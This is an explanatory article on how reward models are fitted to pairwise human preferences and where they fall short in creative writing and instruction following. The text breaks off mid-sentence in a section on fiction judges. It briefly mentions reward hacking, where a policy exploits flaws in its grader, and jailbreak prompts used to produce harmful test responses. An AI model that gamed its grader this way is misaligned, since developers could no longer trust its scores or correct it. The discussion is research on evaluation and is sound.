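# Reward models trained on pairwise preferences, and their limits in creative writing and instruction following

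## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using human preferences between answers. The data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt (the user's request) and a label that records which one an annotator preferred. A reward model learns from these pairs to predict human choices. It then scores new answers written by the policy, the language model that will eventually serve users, and training shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scores well. No person needs to read these new answers, because the score replaces a human judgment.

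The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, traces RLHF to problems that are hard to specify and to "the often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". Most readers can say which of two short stories they liked better, even though few could write down what makes one better than the other. Creative writing therefore seems well suited to RLHF, as does instruction following when a request leaves room for interpretation.

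Researchers disagree about how well the method works for creative writing and instruction following. A reward model may fail because the pairwise label records a choice but not the reasons for it, or because the model fits a single score to those labels. The label and the score may also both be adequate but the data poor, for example because there are too few pairs or because the annotators have little in common with the eventual readers. Each fault needs a different fix, so it matters which one an experiment has exposed.

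### Why annotators compare

A score out of five carries more information than a choice between two answers and would seem simpler to collect, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. A model trained on such scores learns the annotators' scoring habits as well as the quality of the work. A comparison records only which of two pieces the annotator prefers, and harsh and lenient annotators can still agree on that. In this study, comparison improved agreement only modestly. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.777 to 0.923 under comparison and 0.714 to 0.870 under scoring, where 1 would mean an identical order.

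*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap among lawyers. Practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, both by comparing pairs and by scoring against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The researchers had prompted a language model to write the answers at three levels of quality, which gave an intended ranking independent of both methods. The comparisons recovered this ranking with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. On a measure that counts single judgements, the lead was narrower, 0.669 against 0.542, so much of the larger gap came from pooling many noisy choices. The result also applies to the rubrics that came with the tasks, and criteria written to separate the three quality levels might have done better.

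There are also practical reasons to collect preferences rather than ratings. Ratings are scarcer, according to *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), because fine-grained scores take more labour and need precise instructions. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 finding that annotators took longer and agreed less when they gave scores than when they ranked. Researchers who evaluate text generators have still tended to collect scores, because the number of possible comparisons grows rapidly as more systems are added. Reward modelling largely avoids this problem because an annotator only has to compare a handful of responses to each prompt.

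The strongest argument for comparisons is that people give them more consistently than scores. The evidence that models also learn better from them is mixed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons mainly for their consistency in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then tested both forms with simulated feedback, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons worked much better on robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. Neither form won consistently on Atari games. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) collects further mixed results and points out that developers sometimes convert numerical ratings into pairs when they could have used the numbers.

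### History of the method

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to place handwriting samples, children's drawings or school compositions on a scale of excellence without anyone assigning a number. Thurstone supposed that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next. The closer two specimens are in merit, the more often the judge's ranking of them will switch, so the proportion of judgements that favour one over the other measures the distance between them. Applying this to a group of judges required a further assumption, which Thurstone thought safe if the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the work. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula now in general use. The Elo ratings of chess players use the same arithmetic.

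Christiano and colleagues brought reward models trained on pairwise preferences into modern reinforcement learning in 2017. They showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game, and fitted a reward model to their choices. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from its smaller model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, while a model ten times the size that had only imitated human examples was preferred 43% of the time.

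Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the recipe to all kinds of requests, producing InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Those models are obsolete, but the recipe is still in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained Bradley-Terry reward models on annotators' choices to improve the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations.

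### The pipeline

InstructGPT is still the clearest example. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, a general language model, to imitate those answers. The resulting model generated most of the responses for comparison and was the starting point for both the reward model and the policy.

Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 labelled pairs and nine give 36. These labels are far from independent, because the same response appears in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in as many as K−1 separate updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single update, which also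 saved computation because the model had to process each response only once.

Developers build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model. That layer normally gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token. The small layer that replaces it has a single output. In the usual design, which Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, the new layer takes the model's internal state at the last token, after the model has processed the whole prompt and response, and converts it into one number, the reward. A model that reads one response and gives it one number is called a scalar reward model.

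At first the numbers mean nothing, and training has to bring them into line with the labels. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

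loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores two poems 1.2 and 0.4, and the annotator preferred the first. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Training pushes the first score up and the second down, each with a gradient weight of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which sets the strength of the correction. If the annotator had preferred the second poem, the probability would have been 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the weight 0.69, making the correction more than twice as strong. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

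The formula uses only the difference between the two poems' scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a reward of 1.2 does not by itself mean that a poem is good. To set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Each comparison is also between responses to the same prompt, so nothing in the data ties the score of a poem to the score of a business letter. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* warns that such models can lack calibration across prompts. The formula also makes assumptions about human preference, including that one number per response is enough to represent it.

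Annotators often report how much better one response is than the other. Anthropic, for example, used an eight-point scale for an early version of Claude. But Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that in practice almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss function for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Developers therefore discard the grades more by choice than because pairwise comparison requires it.

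Developers measure a reward model's held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs on which it picks the response that people preferred, to check that it has learned more than its labellers' quirks. Random guessing would score 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models reached 72.4% accuracy on labellers from the training groups and 69.6% on the group left out. This small drop suggests that what the models learn from some labellers carries over to others, though all the labellers came through the same few vendors.

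What remains is to train the policy. It receives fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), writes a response to each, and gets one score for the complete text. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts it to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model would have written it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β set to 0.1 the response forfeits 0.23 points of reward.

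Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of output, which is important for stories and poems. It also keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, because the scores become unreliable outside that range and optimizing hard for them can make the writing worse. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the new policy's responses and repeat the process.

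### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same pairs can train a policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the known best solution to the objective above, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting β log(π/π₀) for r in the Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives a loss for the policy itself. Minimising it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy orders wrongly, and the policy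 does not have to generate any text during training. DPO still relies on pairwise labels and the Bradley-Terry formula, so objections to either apply to it as well.

### Other kinds of grader

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so Nie and colleagues trained a second model that reads two responses together and classifies which is better. They used the scalar scores for reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each response, and used both models to choose which version to release. They included the second model in that choice to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the grader without doing the task better. They also filtered their pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, to keep the preference model from overfitting to these surface features.

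Generative reward models keep the language model's ability to write. Developers train them to state in words which response is better, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) consider these models easier to interpret than scalar models, but argue that a version that compares two responses does not fit the way training later uses it, while a version that grades one response at a time needs expensive absolute ratings. Their method trains the single-response version on ordinary preference pairs.

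A zero-shot judge is a general language model that is prompted, but not specifically trained, to compare or grade responses. Under a widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge must weigh factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, avoid favouring the longer response or the one shown first, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Such judges are attractive because they cost less than human preference data. A typical contract for human data runs to about $500,000, by Lambert's estimate, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches. Many developers now use them to produce preference pairs as well as to evaluate finished models.

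A rubric instead lists in advance what a good response contains. The rubrics in Yang and colleagues' legal benchmark award points for elements of structure, style and substance and subtract them for invented facts or irrelevant material. A rubric made up only of yes-or-no questions is a checklist. A person or a language model can apply a rubric, and anyone can see afterwards where the points came from, unlike with a scalar reward. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of.

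### Checkable answers and subjective domains

All of these graders estimate a judgement. In mathematics, a firmer check is often possible. A verifier is any program or model that checks or grades a response automatically. Where the correct result is known, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare it with the model's final answer. Software tests do the same for programs. Such checks don't depend on anyone's taste, and they give the same result whoever runs them.

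Checkable and subjective domains differ in where the label comes from. In a checkable domain it comes from a fact about the answer, while in a subjective one it comes from a person's response to the text. The pairwise format doesn't separate the two, because correctness labels can be used with or without pairs. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train on the usual loss, which, as Lambert notes, still produces a Bradley-Terry reward model. An outcome reward model instead learns from single solutions marked correct or incorrect.

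A domain is subjective to the extent that no check independent of the judges can settle which response is better. Two careful readers may understand the request, know the same facts and still choose differently without either being wrong. Lambert's lecture illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT, for which there is no answer key. Stiennon and colleagues count even summarization as subjective, because they consider its quality hard to quantify without human judgement.

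Outside evidence, such as a court ruling or usage data, doesn't necessarily show how good a text is. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can fail on bad facts, while a weak one can win because the law is on its side. Nie and colleagues found that a new chat model increased usage by up to 19.4% on their measure of depth of engagement. That measure is objective, but people may keep talking to a character for reasons other than the quality of its replies.

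A single request can also combine objective and subjective criteria. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase letters. A program can check the letters, and a developer can create a preference pair without human labelling by sampling one response with the lowercase instruction and one without it. But a reader still has to judge whether the description is vivid or dull. Such requests are common, with open-ended generation and brainstorming making up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data.

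## What a single score can and cannot represent

A scalar reward model must combine every judgement about a text, including whether a description is vivid or dull, into one number. The Bradley-Terry formula relates these numbers to people's choices, but only under several assumptions about the people choosing. When those assumptions are false, the fitted scores can rank stories in an order that most readers would reject.

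### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about annotators that the formula needs. They assume that each response to a prompt has one true value, the same for everybody. An annotator perceives each value with some personal error and picks the response that seems better. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B is then σ of A's true value minus B's. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, the same steps lead to Thurstone's 1927 model.

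The exact curve matters less than the assumption that readers disagree because of error. On this account, if one reader prefers a spare story and another an ornate one, they still have the same taste, and at least one of them has misjudged which story ranks higher.

The formula also constrains how win rates relate to one another. If 60% of readers prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then 69% must prefer A to C, because the differences in score add up. The model therefore cannot represent circular preferences, in which most readers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that a full table of win rates among n items has n(n−1)/2 free quantities, while the Bradley-Terry model has n−1. For the nine responses that an InstructGPT labeller might rank, 8 numbers have to account for 36 win rates. Using fewer numbers makes the model practical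 to fit, but it cannot express any pattern that needs more than 8.

Scores for different prompts do not share a common scale. This does no harm when the scores train a policy, which only has to choose among responses to a given prompt. It can mislead a developer who applies one cutoff to all prompts, for example to remove weak stories from a training set.

The label records which response won, but not how strong the preference was or the reason for it. The gap between two fitted scores therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better they think it is. If every reader prefers the copy of a poem without a spelling mistake, training keeps widening the gap, even if the mistake hardly bothers anyone. The gap is zero when readers split evenly over a new ending, although they may all feel strongly about it. Because the label also doesn't show whether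 the annotator objected to the plot or the spelling, some researchers add written critiques.

### Pooling readers who disagree

Suppose that 60% of readers rank three stories in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other stories. Yet if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A, with C set to 0, so the model predicts that A will usually lose to B.

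| Comparison | Readers who prefer the first story | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The loss is lowest when each story's predicted win rates have the same sum as its actual win rates. The actual rates add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. The story with the highest total gets the highest score. That story is B, and most of its total comes from its unanimous win over C. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the same example with five labellers and point out that a policy optimized fully against such scores would always produce B.

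Ranking by total wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry scores always follow the Borda order if annotators compare pairs drawn uniformly at random, the data is unlimited and the model can give each response any score. They trace the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but isn't given to the reward model. In the example above, the hidden context is the reader's group, but it could equally be the criterion an annotator had in mind.

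Putting B first may not be a mistake. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of readers rank A last, and an editor who could print only one story might reasonably pick B. But the Borda count can also fail to put first the story that gives the most enjoyment overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60% of people value one option at 10 and the rest value it at 0, for an average of 6. A second option is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, for an average of 2.8, and everyone values a third at 2. The first option has the highest average and wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The second still gets the highest Borda count, because it beats the third 90% of the time.

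The result's dependence on what else is in the pool is harder to defend. Without C, which no reader ranks first, A would beat B by 60 to 40. The order also changes if annotators compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs. The fitted scores are then about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B, although no reader has changed their mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also reflects the sampling scheme and the loss function. In RLHF, the pool usually consists of whatever an earlier version of the policy wrote.

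Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first.

The same researchers tested hidden context on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that a reward model could not infer the criterion from the prompt. They then tested the models on 187 pairs, each with a safe response and a harmful one produced by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards). A reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. It also picked the more helpful response less often than a model trained only on helpfulness (68.2%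 against 72.6%). Fiction annotators could create a similar mixture if some valued originality and others polish, and the data would not show which criterion each annotator had used.

### A divisive story and an ordinary one

An experimental story that half the readers love and half dislike gets the same score as a competent one that everybody finds ordinary, because each wins half the comparisons between them.

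A divisive story and an ordinary one can get the same score even when both are compared with other stories. Suppose we add a story that everyone finds slightly better than the ordinary one and another that everyone finds slightly worse. The divisive story splits readers evenly against each of the other three, which gives it 1.5 wins if an even split counts as half a win. The ordinary story also gets 1.5, because it ties with the divisive one, always loses to the better one and always beats the worse one. The fitted model predicts that the better story will beat either of them 78% of the time, but it actually beats the ordinary story every time and the divisive story half the time. The labels contained evidence that readers were divided, and fitting a single score lost it.

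Pairwise labels do not show whether the enjoyment of readers who love a piece outweighs the dislike of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give two cases that produce identical data. In the first, one option is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, while its rival is worth 0 to everyone. In the second, the option is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, and the rival is still worth 0. The option is better than its rival on average in the first case and worse in the second, but its win rate is 50% in both. No algorithm given only the winners can tell the two cases apart, however many readers take part.

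When two responses earn the same reward, the KL penalty leads the policy to produce them in the same proportions as the starting model did. If the starting model rarely wrote experimental stories, equal scores won't lead the policy to write more of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling people's preferences ranks responses by their average value if tastes vary independently and to the same extent for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The ranking can be wrong when some responses divide readers more than others do, which seems likely for experimental fiction and unlikely for a request to correct a date.

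### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and the last third C, A, B. Every reader is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this pattern, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. A reward model fitted to these preferences gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

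Liu and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there are no such cycles. The earlier example with the 60–40 split has no cycle, so suitable scores exist, but ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't find them. A different fitting rule could therefore fix that example while keeping a single score. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes one such method, which weights the Bradley-Terry loss by the majority verdict on each pair. A developer would first have to find out what the majority prefers, which usually means paying several people to label the same pair.

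It is unclear how often cycles occur in real preference data. When Liu and colleagues randomly divided simulated populations among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the populations produced a cycle. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, if annotators draw their rankings independently and no response is too heavily favoured. Both results concern hypothetical populations. A cycle also doesn't have to include the best response. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats all of them.

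A single person might also have circular preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A reader might choose between one pair of stories by their plots and between the next by their prose. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes whether individuals behave this way as a long-standing research question. Its argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a group's preferences can be circular even if each person's are consistent.

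### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that they do not need accurate probabilities. If a developer samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same response. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency and prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotators will also agree with the true order most of the time.

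Developers can fit a score in more than one way. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a response had won its comparison, without using the competing response as input, and used the classifier's output as the reward. Across more than 12,000 training runs, these classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, especially when many labels were wrong. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

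They also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, mainly when responses to the same prompt were too similar to be informative. Such comparisons would also put different prompts on a common scale. But all the labels came from a gold evaluator, an existing reward model used as a stand-in for true quality. People may find these comparisons much harder, for example when judging whether a sonnet is better than a business letter.

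In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the spacing of the rewards matters as well as their order. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect as halving the penalty.

The more serious difficulty is that order consistency presupposes a true order. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has one true value, and their simulated annotators differ from it only by random error. They answer the objection that the logistic curve may be wrong, but they don't settle whether A or B should come first when 60% of readers prefer one and 40% the other, because those readers share no ranking for the scores to recover.

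### Alternatives to a single score

Distributional reward models drop the assumption that a response has one value. The models that Siththaranjan and colleagues built output either a mean and a spread for each response or probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. With a mean m and a spread s, the probability that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. A large spread pulls every prediction towards 50%, which is how the divisive story behaved. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, the mean-and-spread model attributed only 53% of the variation in value to the text itself. The figures were 89% and 77% when the labels followed helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone. The model had thus detected the hidden context without being told about it.

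The extra information did little to improve accuracy. The two distributional models picked the more helpful response 68.4% and 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the standard model. But when the researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted values, the ten-value model's preference for harmful responses fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This caution makes sense for dangerous requests, though in fiction the same rule would penalize stories that divide readers. The mean-and-spread model still cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

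General preference models can represent cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the approach for language models, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. These models represent each response as a list of coordinates instead of a single number. In the simplest case, the coordinates place each response on a circle, and the comparison score for two responses is the sine of the angle between them. Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign. Three stories spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin. Multiplying the sine by 0.8 before applying the sigmoid reproduces the two-thirds majorities of the cycle above. More coordinates allow more complicated patterns of preference.

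The computation required is modest and, according to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), grows in proportion to the number of responses, even though the number of pairs grows much faster. The bigger problem is that there may no longer be a best response, so a developer cannot simply train the policy to maximise the reward.

In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy, called a Nash equilibrium. When preferences among the three stories form an evenly balanced cycle, this policy writes each story a third of the time. It also reacts less abruptly to small changes in the population. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three types of reader are almost equally common.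 A slight change in their proportions makes standard RLHF switch entirely from one response to another, while the Nash policy adjusts its mixture by a few percentage points at most.

Nash learning does not always protect minority preferences. Liu and colleagues proved that, without the KL penalty, it produces a mixture of responses only if no response beats every other by a majority. With the 60–40 readers, it would always write A, which 40% of them like least. It is also more cumbersome to run, because the preference model cannot score a response in isolation and training needs a second policy to supply opposing responses. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current policy and the starting one as this second policy.

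### Which limits more data would remove

In the data used to train reward models, a response often appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots, had over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models when Sun and colleagues cited it, or more than 26,000 per model on average. A reward model can still score individual responses because it predicts scores from features that many texts share. Sun and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the estimated differences in reward approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. More data should therefore reduce the effect of random labelling errors and improve scores in genres that the original data barely covered.

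Some failures call for a better network. If a linear reward model can use only one feature, and three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on it, the model can rank them in only two of the six possible orders. Nasipuri and colleagues use this example to explain how a linear reward model can contradict even a unanimous preference. More preference pairs would not fix this, but richer features might. Large reward models learn their own features, so the problem should be less severe for them.

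Other problems need a different kind of data. Suppose half the readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, although now everyone puts C in the middle instead of B. No number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish these two populations, but asking each reader to rank all three stories would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a more general result, that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings for InstructGPT, then split them into pairs for training.

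Pairwise choices pooled from many readers don't show how strongly each reader prefers one story, no matter how many pairs are collected. If one reader could make the same choice many times, how often they picked each story would show how close the two were for that reader. In pooled data, a 60–40 split in favour of A could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that two groups hold firm and opposite views.

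Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much satisfaction real users could lose when a model is trained on a single fitted score, which they describe as belonging to a "mythical" user who best explains everybody's choices. In their model, each user values responses between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the response they value more. At β = 5, a user chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time. Even so, if each user supplies one comparison, there are populations in which no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average satisfaction, however many users take part. For large β, standard RLHF can guarantee at most about half of the best possible guarantee, while Nash learning matches it. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

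Asking readers how much better one story is than another would supply some of the missing information, but it would bring back the problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, which is that readers use rating scales differently.

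## How far people agree, and whether they can say why

A reward model can learn a shared ranking of stories only if readers have one. Researchers can easily measure how often two people make the same choice, but finding out why they differ is harder, because the recorded choices don't show whether a labeller was inattentive or had unusual tastes.

### Agreement in the early datasets

In the summarization data that Stiennon and colleagues collected, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, on 73% of a set of comparisons between summaries from one of their smaller models, so poor training of the labellers can't explain most of the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues later reported agreement of about 73% among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data.

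Agreement also depended on how different the two summaries were. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one was a human-written reference and the other came from a model trained only to imitate human examples. When they discussed a comparison, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the initial disagreement probably came from oversights, such as missing a factual error that a colleague could point out, although discussion can also persuade people of a view they would not have reached alone.

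Older figures for agreement are lower, partly because the task was harder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an author and a hired labeller each picked the best of four texts. They made the same choice for 38% of Reddit summaries and 44% of passages meant to convey a particular sentiment, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) reports that two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

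Because the rate of chance agreement varies like this, many studies report kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When people choose each of two options equally often, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

### Why labellers disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines that assumption using individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose creators had released only combined verdicts. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators compared each pair and could declare a tie or call their preference slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the difference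 between their two scores.

A pair of responses counts as diverging here if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

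The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. The table shows how often the main ones occurred. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
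| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The other categories concern refusals, which divided annotators mainly in MultiPref.

One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a database command prompt and asked what came next. Both readings are reasonable, and more careful labelling would not settle which one the user meant. Another user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", so annotators had to choose between two pieces of nonsense verse based on aesthetic taste.

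Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Two responses may differ greatly in length, for example, but annotators may have disagreed because one of them was in a hurry. When three of the researchers classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The annotators also didn't judge any pair twice, so the study doesn't show how stable their choices were.

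The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset to see whether the gap between two responses' scores narrowed when people disagreed. It hardly did, even when training included every annotator's label and not just the majority verdict. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the model trained on majority verdicts still gave the higher-scoring response an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs where people agreed. When the researchers used narrow gaps to identify pairs with strong opposing preferences, the method scored 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

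The formula can represent an even split with equal scores, so it can't be the only cause. The models had failed to learn from other pairs which kinds of response divide people. Another of the researchers' models predicted a mean and a spread for each response and learned from ties and the strength of each preference. It scored 0.62 at finding divisive pairs and was as accurate as the ordinary model at picking preferred responses (66.4% against 66.3%). A similar design by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only the winner of each comparison, scored 0.55 and picked the preferred response 53% of the time. The ties and preference strengths, which developers usually discard, were therefore useful here.

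A zero-shot judge was equally poor at recognising when annotators disagreed. It named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which their preferences diverged and 73% of those on which they agreed.

### Expert and lay readers of fiction

Taste and the reader's background should both matter more in fiction than in these general requests. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models from 2024 followed the same instructions to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers then served as expert judges, choosing between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. Three experts and five college-educated lay readers, from a group of 131 recruited online, judged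 each pair.

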